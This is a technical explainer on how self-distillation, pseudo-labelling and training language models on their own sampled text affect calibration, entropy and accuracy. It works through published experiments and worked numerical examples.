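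Experiments by Zhang and Sabuncu also suggest that self-distillation acts as regularisation, which means it stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The accuracy gain from self-distillation shrank as they added training images or increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

### Temperature on the teacher only

The calibration gain depends on whose logits are divided by T during training. The original form of distillation divides both the teacher's and the student's, while Zhang and Sabuncu divide only the teacher's.

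Suppose the student imitates its targets perfectly and α = 0. If both sets of logits are divided by 3 during training, the two distributions match when the student's logits equal the teacher's, apart from an added constant. At its normal temperature of 1, the trained student is then exactly as confident as the teacher, and it gives "dog" 0.73 on the ambiguous photo. If only the teacher's logits are divided by 3, the student's logits must shrink to a third of the teacher's to match, again apart from a constant, and the trained student gives "dog" 0.50.

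Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 agree with this. Students trained with temperature applied to both teacher and student had almost the same ECE as their teachers. Students trained with temperature applied only to the teacher were generally much better calibrated, but with α = 0.4 and temperatures above 3 their ECE was relatively high, probably because the teacher's predictions had become too unconfident. Accuracy was still excellent at T = 4, so choosing the temperature by accuracy alone would have produced a poorly calibrated model. They suggest choosing α and T by the loss on true labels, which reflects both accuracy and calibration.

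A student trained this way that imitates its teacher perfectly is the same as the teacher with its temperature raised. Temperature scaling has the same effect without training a second network. Zhang and Sabuncu compare self-distillation with ordinary training and with label smoothing, but not with temperature scaling applied after training, so their results don't show that self-distillation calibrates a classifier better than temperature scaling does. Its clearer advantage is that it improves accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do.

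### Each round as stronger regularisation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, give a mathematical account of why a few rounds can help and many can hurt. They study regression, where the model predicts numbers. The fit minimises the mean squared error plus c times a penalty on complicated functions, which is a form of ridge regression. If y is the list of training labels, the predictions on the training points are

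f = Vᵀ D (D + cI)⁻¹ V y

V rewrites the labels as a combination of basic patterns, and D is a diagonal matrix with a positive number d for each pattern. The penalty determines these numbers, which are large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. The fit therefore keeps a fraction d / (d + c) of each pattern in the labels.

Self-distillation uses the predictions f as the labels for the next fit, so the fractions kept in each fit multiply. With c = 1, the original training keeps 0.9 of a simple pattern with d = 9 and 0.5 of a complicated one with d = 1. After three rounds of self-distillation, which makes four fits in all, 0.66 of the simple pattern remains but only 0.06 of the complicated one. In the paper, c isn't constant because the training error that each fit may leave is fixed. As the targets shrink, c has to grow, so the later rounds remove even more than in this example.

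Their theorem gives a minimum rate for this process. Let r be the size of the original labels relative to the permitted error. After t fits, the fraction that remains of a pattern with a larger value d_k, divided by the fraction that remains of one with a smaller value d_j, is at least

((r − 1 + d_min/d_j) / (r − 1 + d_min/d_k))^t

where d_min is the smallest d. The expression in the outer brackets is greater than 1, so the lower bound grows exponentially with t. The solution comes to depend on fewer and fewer patterns, or basis functions. If the noise in the labels is mostly in the complicated patterns, the first rounds remove noise and reduce overfitting. Later rounds also remove real structure, and the model underfits. Eventually the targets become so small that predicting zero everywhere satisfies the permitted error, and the solution collapses. The theorem holds for t up to (r − 1)/κ,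 where κ is the largest d divided by the smallest, and the same number is a guaranteed minimum of rounds before collapse.

Stopping a single fit early doesn't have the same effect. Permitting a larger error only increases c, and no matter how large c is, one fit can't shrink the d = 1 pattern more than nine times as much as the d = 9 pattern. Four fits at c = 1 shrink it about 10.5 times as much.

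The researchers illustrated the theory with 11 noisy points from a sine curve. The first rounds improved the fit, later ones flattened the curve too much, and the solution collapsed after the third round. They also trained ResNet and VGG image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeating each chain of rounds ten times. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, which the theory doesn't cover. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, accuracy generally kept rising over ten generations, but the theory doesn't predict when an ordinary neural network will reach its peak.

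Mobahi and colleagues' theory extends to classification by fitting a separate function to each class's 0-or-1 label. Every round of self-distillation shrinks the outputs, so too many rounds make predictions too weak rather than too extreme. Training on hard pseudo-labels removes this safeguard because it resets the chosen class's target to 1 in every round. The outputs in this theory aren't probabilities, and Mobahi and colleagues don't measure calibration.

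### Overconfident teachers

A soft target can also be overconfident. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) describe such a target as a mixture of the label, with weight k, and a calibrated prediction, with weight 1 − k. If the teacher has weight λ in the student's loss, the label's total weight is 1 − λ + λk and the calibrated prediction's is λ(1 − k). Their CIFAR-100 experiments used λ = 0.9, so a teacher with k = 0.5 would put 55% of the weight on the label instead of the nominal 10%. At k = 1, distillation becomes ordinary training on labels. The mixture is a simplification that assumes the teacher is overconfident in the labelled class, which is reasonable for training images it has already fitted.

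They tested this by applying the standard temperature of 4 to both networks, then raising the teacher's alone by a further factor of 1.5. The table shows their results for two pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. Overconfidence here is the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Teacher and student | Extra temperature on the teacher | Teacher's overconfidence (%) | Student's overconfidence (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
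|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | None | 11.2 | 11.1 | 75.33 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 75.85 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | None | 9.3 | 16.9 | 72.69 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 73.66 |

In the pair of wide residual networks (WRNs), which share a design but differ in depth, the student was almost exactly as overconfident as its teacher, as Zhang and Sabuncu had found when they applied temperature to both teacher and student. The small extra correction to the teacher removed about three-quarters of the student's overconfidence. The ShuffleNetV1 student was much more overconfident than its teacher and remained fairly overconfident after the correction, so a student can be poorly calibrated even when its teacher is well calibrated.

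Kim and colleagues also trained two student architectures with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's accuracy. They conclude that calibration is what makes a good teacher, but their results leave open the possibility that softness matters more than calibration itself. After the correction, the ResNet32x4 teacher was slightly underconfident, and its calibration error across all classes, not just the top-ranked one, had risen from 0.081 to 0.131. Yet its student became more accurate and better calibrated. They attribute this to the underconfident teacher balancing the fully confident labels in the loss.

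Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, had earlier found a weaker effect on the easier CIFAR-10. Temperatures between about 1.3 and 1.5 reduced the ECE of their ResNet teachers from 0.031–0.035 to 0.014–0.021. Student accuracy rose in eight of nine teacher–student pairs, by at most half a percentage point.

Distillation can also leave calibration slightly worse than ordinary training does. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) used uncorrected teachers, applied temperature to both networks and reduced the weight on the teacher's predictions. On Tiny-ImageNet, the students had lower ECE than the same networks trained from scratch (0.103 compared with 0.146). ECE was also lower for five of six teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, but it was higher for all three pairs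 on CIFAR-10 (for example, 0.034 compared with 0.031) and all three on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes. The teachers and students had different architectures, so the results aren't direct evidence about self-distillation, but they show that soft targets alone don't ensure better calibration.

Mishra and colleagues lowered the students' ECE without calibrating the teacher. They replaced the ordinary label term in the students' loss with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and weights the two images' labels by the area each occupies. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell to about 0.02 and accuracy rose. Because the mixed labels usually split the probability between two classes, the label term no longer trained the students to be completely certain.

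## Classifiers trained on their own hard labels

Image classifiers can also become overconfident when they train on their own hard labels, so model type alone can't explain the contrast between well-calibrated classifiers and overconfident language models. The evidence comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones that it labels itself. Comparing this setting with born-again networks doesn't fully isolate the effect of the target, because the accuracy of the labels also differs. A born-again teacher labels images it has already fitted, so its top answer is nearly always right, while a network that labels new images makes many mistakes.

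### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed making a classifier more certain about its unlabelled data:

loss = cross-entropy on labelled examples + λ · entropy on unlabelled examples

The weight λ controls how much the unlabelled examples count. The usual justification for lowering the entropy is the cluster assumption that examples of the same class lie in clumps with sparse regions between them. If the boundary between two classes cuts through a clump, many examples lie close to it and get uncertain predictions. Lowering the entropy moves the boundary towards a gap between clumps, where it probably belongs.

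Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used a simpler method with a similar effect. The network's most probable class for an unlabelled image becomes the image's pseudo-label, which is treated as the true label in training. Lee says this has the same effect as entropy regularisation.

Suppose a two-class model gives a probability of 0.7 that an unlabelled photo shows a dog. The gradient at the "dog" logit is 0.7 minus the target, and a negative gradient raises the model's confidence.

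| Target made from the prediction of 0.7 | Target for "dog" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Softened at temperature 3 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| Left as it is | 0.70 | 0 |
| Sharpened at temperature 0.4 | 0.89 | −0.19 |
| Hard label | 1.00 | −0.30 |

With the hard label, one gradient step of size 1 on the two logits raises the probability of "dog" to 0.81, and a second raises it to 0.86. The pseudo-label stays the same because "dog" is still the top class, so further steps keep moving the probability towards 1. A sharpened soft target also moves it towards 1 if the model keeps recomputing the target, because the target is always more confident than the current prediction.

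Most later methods accept a pseudo-label only when the model is confident enough. FixMatch, a common baseline, makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one weakly altered (by a flip or a small shift) and one strongly altered. If the top probability for the weak version reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.95, its top class ŷ becomes the label for the strong version:

loss = 1[max p(weak) ≥ τ] · (−ln p(ŷ | strong))

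The first factor is 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. FlexMatch and FreeMatch work similarly but adapt the threshold during training.

*Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) splits this loss into two cases. When the two versions have different top classes, the pseudo-label can correct the prediction for the strong version. When they have the same top class, the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's highest probability, a quantity called min-entropy. Minimising it can only make the model more confident in the answer it already gives. In all three methods, more than 80% of the accepted images fell into the second case after the early part of training.

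The researchers argue that min-entropy causes more overconfidence than ordinary entropy because it acts strongly on uncertain predictions. For a two-class prediction of 0.51, the gradient is −0.49 with a hard label (min-entropy) but only −0.01 with entropy, so hard labels can quickly turn a near-even guess into a confident prediction. The argument doesn't extend to predictions that are already confident, because the entropy gradient is larger above about 0.78.

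### Confirmation bias

A wrong pseudo-label affects training as strongly as a right one. Suppose a calibrated model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for each of 100 photos, so 70 of them show dogs. With the true labels, the gradient is −0.3 for those 70 photos and +0.7 for the other 30. The total is zero, so the confidence stays at 0.7. With pseudo-labels, all 100 photos are labeled "dog", so the gradient is −0.3 for every photo and the confidence rises. A network that fits these labels completely ends up 100% confident but only 70% accurate. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

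The threshold filters out wrong labels only as well as the model's calibration allows. *CaliMatch* (2025) proves that the accuracy of the accepted pseudo-labels is at least the threshold minus the calibration error. With a threshold of 0.95 and a calibration error of 0.30, that guarantees only 65% accuracy. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found that FixMatch and FlexMatch models on CIFAR-100 were right less than 65% of the time when their confidence was above 90%. These models probably had only four labels per class, since both methods' overall accuracy was above 70% when they had more.

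Training also raises confidence, which lets more wrong labels pass the confidence threshold. In *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) tracked FixMatch and the related method UDA on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. Average confidence on the unlabelled images kept rising, while the accepted pseudo-labels became less accurate. Test accuracy rose at first and then fell.

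Li and Qin (2026) point out in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?* that confidence alone can't reveal this problem, because it approaches 1 for wrong labels too. Their method for outlining organs and tumours in scans also checks whether two branches of the network agree. Removing these checks lowered the average overlap with the reference outlines only slightly, from 86.23% to 85.68%. Li and Qin didn't measure calibration error.

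### How overconfident the models became

Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model's overconfidence gap can't exceed its error rate. If most of the ECE comes from overconfidence, dividing the ECE by the error rate shows roughly how close the model is to complete certainty. A ratio of 1 would mean the model is certain of every answer.

Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues trained small vision transformers, a type of image network. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 31.28% and an ECE of 27.77%, so the ratio of ECE to error rate was 0.89. With 400 labels, the error rate was 19.42% and the ECE was 13.45%, a ratio of 0.69. The ratios were between 0.64 and 0.72 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and STL-10, a set of photographs of ten classes of object. The researchers also plotted accuracy against confidence on CIFAR-100 for a network trained only on the labelled images,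 which was less accurate than FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch but better calibrated.

One way to reduce overconfidence is to penalize the model when its top logit exceeds another by more than a set margin. For FreeMatch on STL-10 with 40 labels, this penalty cut ECE from 10.49% to 3.74%, while the error rate only fell from 14.88% to 13.18%, so most of the improvement in calibration must have come from lower confidence. This supports the view that very large logit differences contribute to overconfidence.

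Loh and colleagues changed the last layer of the network instead. Their version samples the layer's weights several times, averages the resulting predictions, and accepts a pseudo-label only if the predictions vary little. For UDA on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 59.7% and ECE fell from 0.491 to 0.310. They conclude that better calibration leads to better accuracy, and found the two strongly correlated across different settings of FixMatch and a second method.

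That correlation is partly automatic. When a model is nearly certain about everything, its ECE is close to its error rate, so anything that prevents errors also lowers ECE. In the UDA example, the ratio of ECE to error rate fell only from 0.88 to 0.77, so most of the drop in ECE came from fewer errors. The change to the last layer is better evidence, but it altered both the predictions and the rule for accepting them, so the gain in accuracy may not be due to calibration alone.

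### Calibration over successive rounds

In *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021) measured calibration after each round of pseudo-labelling. They first trained networks on the 5,000 labelled images in STL-10. In three further rounds, they added the 10,000, 20,000 and then 30,000 unlabelled images with the lowest-entropy predictions, using the top class as a hard label. Some of the unlabelled images show objects outside the ten classes, so any pseudo-label for them would be wrong.

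The paper's measure is the overconfidence gap. Its formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, which would make overconfidence negative, but positive values mean overconfidence in the paper's discussion and in the table.

| Model | Accuracy, start → round 3 | Overconfidence gap, start → rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% → 74.1% | 0.134 → 0.145, 0.157, 0.166 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.2% → 73.7% | 0.050 → 0.079, 0.114, 0.094 |
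| Wide-ResNet-50 | 63.7% → 70.4% | 0.114 → 0.155, 0.158, 0.168 |
| Ensemble of all three | 70.5% → 78.9% | −0.013 → 0.013, 0.032, 0.051 |

The ensemble averages the predictions of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data, to label the images for the next round. It was more accurate than the single networks and much less overconfident, but its overconfidence still grew every round. In all four rows, mean confidence rose about 1.7 to 2.7 times as much as accuracy. Each round also used more pseudo-labels than the last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of adding pseudo-labels.

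### Softer targets in the same setting

The evidence is mixed on whether soft pseudo-labels avoid the miscalibration seen with hard ones. UDA uses soft pseudo-labels sharpened at a temperature of 0.4, yet in tests by Loh and colleagues it was no better calibrated than FixMatch on most benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it was much worse, with an ECE of 0.491 compared with 0.366 for FixMatch. This makes sense if the effect depends on the target's confidence relative to the prediction's, since a target sharpened at 0.4 still raises confidence.

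Unsharpened targets don't guarantee good calibration either. SimMatch trains on the unmodified probabilities from the weakly altered image. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.60% for it on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels, at an error rate of 15.46%. Fitting the hard labels of the few labelled images probably makes the network overconfident, and training on its soft targets then makes it overconfident on the unlabelled images too.

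Label smoothing is a more direct test because it changes only the targets. Rahman and colleagues applied it to SoftMatch, which gives less weight to less confident pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, smoothing lowered ECE from 19.58% to 7.88% and hardly changed the error rate. It helped FixMatch less in the same setting, lowering ECE from 21.19% to 17.37%. On SVHN, an easier dataset of house numbers, the same smoothing raised SoftMatch's ECE from 1.17% to 7.80% with 100 labels per class. A network that fits these smoothed labels gives its top class a probability of about 0.91, but the SVHN model was right 97% of the time, so it probably became underconfident. Softer targets can therefore remove much of the overconfidence, but the right amount of softening depends on the model's accuracy.

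### When higher accuracy outweighs higher confidence

Pseudo-labelling can improve calibration if accuracy rises by more than confidence. Rahman and colleagues report error rates and ECE for FixMatch and for ordinary supervised training. The supervised CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet models had many more labels than FixMatch. STL-10 includes images that were never labelled, so its supervised model presumably trained only on the labelled ones.

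| Dataset | Training | Error (%) | ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | FixMatch, 4 labels per class | 36.34 | 32.66 | 0.90 |
| STL-10 | FixMatch, 100 labels per class | 6.20 | 4.22 | 0.68 |
| STL-10 | Supervised | 34.41 | 24.14 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | FixMatch, 100 labels per class | 22.88 | 15.73 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 19.42 | 6.77 | 0.35 |
| SVHN | FixMatch, 100 labels per class | 2.04 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
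| SVHN | Supervised | 2.19 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | FixMatch, 10% of labels | 43.54 | 9.44 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | Supervised | 21.06 | 6.55 | 0.31 |

On STL-10 with 100 labels per class, FixMatch was much better calibrated than the supervised model, and its accuracy was 28 points higher. If the ECE is all overconfidence, mean confidence was about 98% for FixMatch and 90% for the supervised model. The ratio of ECE to error rate was almost the same for both, so FixMatch's better calibration came from making fewer mistakes.

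On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, FixMatch's error rates were close to those of the supervised models, but its ECE was more than twice as high. ImageNet is an exception. FixMatch made twice as many errors there as the supervised model but had a lower ratio of ECE to error, so hard pseudo-labels don't always bring a model close to complete certainty.

The overconfidence gap shrinks exactly when accuracy rises by more than mean confidence. Because the gap can't exceed the error rate, it must shrink if the final error rate is below the original gap, however confident the model becomes. FixMatch met this condition on STL-10 with 100 labels per class, where its error rate was 6.20% and the supervised model's ECE was 24.14%. With four labels per class, it didn't meet the condition, and its calibration was worse than the supervised model's.

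Ghosh and colleagues' ResNet-18, also trained on STL-10, started with a gap of 13.4 points and finished with an error rate of 25.9%, so the condition didn't protect it. Its accuracy rose by 2 points while its mean confidence rose by 5. The unlabelled images came from the same dataset as FixMatch's, but this network learned too little from them to justify its higher confidence.

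## Language models trained on unfiltered samples of their own text

Training on a hard pseudo-label raises a classifier's confidence in its top class. When a language model trains on its own samples, its confidence in its most likely answer rises if it samples that answer and falls if it samples a less likely one. Without filtering, these increases and decreases cancel on average.

### The zero-gradient result

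Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a text y. Cross-entropy training on y moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇ ln p(y), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters. If y is an exact sample from the model, the average direction is

Σ p(y) · ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The average gradient is zero because ∇ ln p equals ∇p divided by p, and the probabilities of all texts always sum to one. Sumit and colleagues give this derivation, as does *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). It holds whether or not the samples are correct, so exact samples don't, on average, push the model towards the truth or towards overconfidence.

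The result applies to the average over all possible samples, before the model is updated. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 and answer B 0.40, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on the two logits. If the sample is A, the probability of A rises to 0.77. If the sample is B, the probability of B rises to 0.69. The changes in the logits average to zero, as derived, but either update makes the model more certain, and its average entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.57 nats. With steps a tenth as large, the average loss of entropy is about a hundred times smaller.

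Sumit and colleagues add that the optimiser also contributes noise. They used a version of AdamW, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, so it keeps moving the weights even when the gradients are pure noise. The derivation rules out a systematic first-order drift but allows other changes. A loop that steadily sharpens the model probably either departs from exact sampling or trains too much on each sample.

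### Temperature, truncation and repetition

Engineers often sample at a temperature below 1 to get cleaner text. At a temperature of 0.7, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.64 and 0.36, so a training step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.04 on average instead of leaving it unchanged. The effect compounds if each new model fits its targets exactly and then generates the next round's data at the same temperature. Temperatures applied in sequence multiply, so after five rounds the model would match the original at a temperature of 0.17 and give A a probability of 0.92. A sampling temperature above 1 has the opposite effect.

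Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them to sum to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed it after finding that text sampled from a model's full distribution was often incoherent. Top-p mostly sharpens predictions that were already confident. With p = 0.95, probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 become 1 and 0, while 0.60 and 0.40 don't change, because neither token reaches 0.95 alone. These small changes add up over a long text. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 at each of 20 steps, sampling from the full distribution produces the most likely text 44% of the time, while top-p sampling produces it every time.

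Repetition means fitting the same sample more than once. In the example with a step size of 1, a second pass raises the probability of A from 0.77 to 0.84 if the model drew A, or that of B from 0.69 to 0.80 if it drew B. Average entropy falls to 0.46 nats. The zero-gradient result no longer applies, because the model has changed since it drew the sample. With enough passes, the probability of the drawn answer approaches 1. If the model was initially calibrated, that answer is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for always choosing A. A real network uses the same weights for many questions, so opposite draws on similar questions partly offset each other.

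Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) show in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* how much the sampling method alone can matter. They fine-tuned a small language model, SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from them. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations for one pass, and repeated the process for nine generations. The table compares the first fine-tuned model with the ninth generation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token on human-written text, so lower is better. Diversity is higher when a text repeats fewer of its own phrases, and human text scores 88.8.

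| How the model sampled its training text | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 13.4 → 14.8 | 47.9 → 46.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 47.9 → 46.6 | 87.4 → 47.4 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 47.9 → 46.4 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Always the top token | 13.4 → 90.2 | 47.9 → 44.0 | 7.0 → 3.0 |

The effect of sampling at a temperature of 0.9 compounds over generations. If each model imitated its training text perfectly, nine generations would be equivalent to a temperature of 0.39. Drayson and colleagues didn't measure calibration for these models, but accuracy and cross-entropy together give a clue. After nine generations, the model trained with a temperature of 0.9 had almost the same next-token accuracy as the one trained with exact sampling, but its cross-entropy was 0.47 nats per token higher. Its probabilities must have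 been much worse, and overconfidence is the likely reason.

Exact sampling can still degrade a model. When Drayson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the older GPT-2, exact sampling raised perplexity from 29.3 to 58.6, a higher final value than any other random sampling method produced. Diversity rose to 99.8, and the text hardly resembled human writing. Each new copy had to learn the previous model's distribution from a limited sample, so errors could accumulate. GPT-2 probably assigned small probabilities to many nonsensical tokens, and without truncation some of them ended up in the next model's training data.

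### Repetition and truncation in the trivia experiment

The trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues combined truncated sampling with repeated training. In each round, the model answered every question once at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, using at most 32 tokens and with its reasoning mode off. The researchers then fine-tuned it on those answers for two passes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and merged these weights into the model before the next round. They ran five rounds with each of three random seeds.

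Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but calibration drifted by +4.9 percentage points, consistently across seeds (standard deviation 0.6). The entropy of the model's answers fell 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token, between the first and last sets it generated for training.

AUROC changed little, but the ranking got somewhat worse among the most confident answers. The fall in accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers amounts to only 8 questions out of 120. But average precision, a ranking measure that gives more weight to the most confident answers, also fell, from 0.782 to 0.741. The 95% confidence interval for this fall excluded zero in each of the three seeds, so a shift in temperature alone doesn't explain this part of the change.

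Truncation reinforced itself over the rounds. At the start, the top token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of the steps, so top-p kept only that token. After five rounds, this happened at 90% of the steps. The sampler preserved 81% of the model's entropy at the start but only 64% at the end, so the samples became less representative of the model's full distribution.

Sumit and colleagues changed one or both of these features to separate the causes. The table gives the entropy kept per round (the average ratio of one round's answer entropy to the previous round's) and the calibration drift after five rounds.

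| Passes over the answers | Sampling | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Entropy change over four rounds | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Top-p 0.95 | 3 | 0.795 | −60% | +4.9 |
| Two | Exact | 1 | 0.856 | −46% | +2.6 |
| Two, over a random half of the answers | Top-p 0.95 | 3 | 0.881 | −40% | −0.3 |
| One | Top-p 0.95 | 3 | 0.944 | −21% | −1.7 |
| One | Exact | 1 | 1.003 | +1% | −7.3 |

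Turning off truncation raised the entropy kept per round by 0.061, and removing the second pass raised it by 0.149. Doing both raised it by 0.208, almost exactly the sum. This supports the conclusion that repetition caused most of the fall in entropy and truncation caused the rest.

A single pass also halves the number of training steps, which might explain its effect. The version with two passes over half of the answers took as many steps as one pass over all of them but kept less entropy (0.881 compared with 0.944), so repetition matters even when the amount of training is the same. It still kept considerably more entropy than the standard loop, so a large part of the benefit of a single pass could come from less training.

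The evidence about what caused the overconfidence is weaker. Repeating half of the answers left a drift of only −0.3 points (standard deviation 2.1 across seeds), so the model stayed roughly calibrated even though it fitted each answer twice. Halving the amount of training was enough to remove the average drift. The experiment therefore shows that repetition lowers entropy, but not that repetition, rather than the number of steps, made the model overconfident.

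### Flat entropy with falling confidence

The version with one pass and exact sampling came closest to the conditions of the zero-gradient result. As predicted, its answer entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last. Yet its final confidence was 7.3 points too low, a larger error than the standard loop's, which was 4.9 points too high. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so almost all of the 7.3-point gap came from lower confidence.

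The model trained on short written answers, while the researchers measured its confidence in option letters, but this difference between the tasks can't fully explain the drift. The zero-gradient result covers all of the model's parameters, so to a first approximation it predicts no average change in confidence in the option letters either. The drift must come from effects that the derivation leaves out, such as limited samples and optimiser noise, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because this version had only one seed. The original model's raw confidence was extremely high, so random changes to the weights may have tended to shrink its large logit differences.

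Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, while shifting the emphasis to tokens it is unsure about lowers it. This explanation fits another result, in which training on two exact samples per question reduced answer entropy by about a third but left the model 6.9 points underconfident. However, they proposed it after seeing the results, and they did not measure the two effects separately in any of the experiments.

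Monitoring the entropy of generated text would not have revealed the problem in either run. Entropy showed no change in the single-pass run with exact sampling. In the run with two samples per question, the model appeared from its entropy to be growing more confident, when it had become too cautious.

These results come from a small model giving short factual answers, and they don't show how confidence changes in long answers or reasoning. Sumit and colleagues repeated part of their calibration analysis on an 8-billion-parameter model, but not the experiments on repetition and truncation. They had set out to test a different hypothesis, that calibration gets worse in an earlier round than accuracy, and drew the distinction between temperature and discrimination only after seeing the data. Results from one of the three seeds supported the original hypothesis and the other two were inconclusive,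 and accuracy didn't clearly fall in any run.

### Simple self-distillation for code

Unfiltered samples can also make a language model more accurate. Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested a method they call simple self-distillation on about 10,000 programming contest problems. They sampled one solution per problem, discarded only empty responses and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the code. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they sampled at a temperature of 1.6, with top-k set to 20, followed by top-p set to 0.8.

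On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program passes the tests, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models improved by between 2.1 and 7.5 points. The researchers searched over sampling settings on the same benchmark, which may have exaggerated the gains somewhat. On a larger set of 374 older problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct still gained 8.5 points.

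Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain by changing the original model's sampling temperature. The model's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature they tried. They explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token makes sense, such as the value that a condition must check. At a fork, several tokens could each begin a workable solution, such as a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but leaves little variety at forks, and raising the temperature to add variety also causes mistakes at locks.

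Training on truncated, high-temperature samples can affect locks and forks differently. The table shows invented probabilities for one lock and one fork, each with six nonsensical tokens at 0.005 apiece, and the training targets that result from the settings used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

| Position | Original probabilities | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.97, plus six at 0.005 | 1 |
| Fork | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.17, plus six at 0.005 | 0.45 / 0.32 / 0.23 |

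The temperature of 1.6 first flattens both distributions. The lock's top token still has a probability of 0.82, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.8, so top-p discards everything else. At the fork, it takes three tokens to reach 0.8, so top-p keeps all the sensible options, and their probabilities are closer together than before. Total entropy at the fork falls from 1.17 to 1.06 nats because top-p removes the nonsensical tokens, but entropy among the three sensible options rises from 1.01 to 1.06 nats.

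Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss at each position splits into separate effects of truncation and temperature:

loss = −ln K + (1 − T) · R + T · D + constant

K is the total probability that the student gives to the tokens that survive truncation, so the first term lowers the loss when the student moves probability away from the other tokens. R is the Rényi entropy (of order 1/T) of the student's distribution among the surviving tokens. Like ordinary entropy, it is higher for more even distributions. Its coefficient is negative when T is above 1, so a more even distribution lowers the loss, while a sharper one lowers it when T is below 1. D measures how far the student's distribution, after applying the temperature T, is from the target, and it keeps the student's relative token probabilities close to the original model's. The loop in the trivia experiment had T = 1, so the R term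 disappears and nothing offsets the sharpening from truncation.

The measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct agree with this account. After training, the most likely tokens held more of the probability, but raising the sampling temperature increased variety among the tokens left after truncation much more than in the original model. Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five sampled programs works, rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. This was a larger gain than in pass@1, so the model had evidently not settled on a single approach to each problem.

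The researchers also tested whether the quality of the training programs mattered. They sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, often because they turned into multilingual gibberish. A model trained on this material still reached a pass@1 of 48.1% when it generated answers with top-k and top-p truncation. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend mainly on learning from correct programs.

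The gibberish result is harder to explain with their theory. Without truncation, a student that fits its targets perfectly is the original model at a higher temperature. The student did best at a sampling temperature of 0.9, so the original model should do equally well at 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 with the same truncation. But the original model never exceeded 43.5% in the temperature tests. Either those tests didn't include a comparable setting, or the student deviated from its targets in a way that improved its performance.

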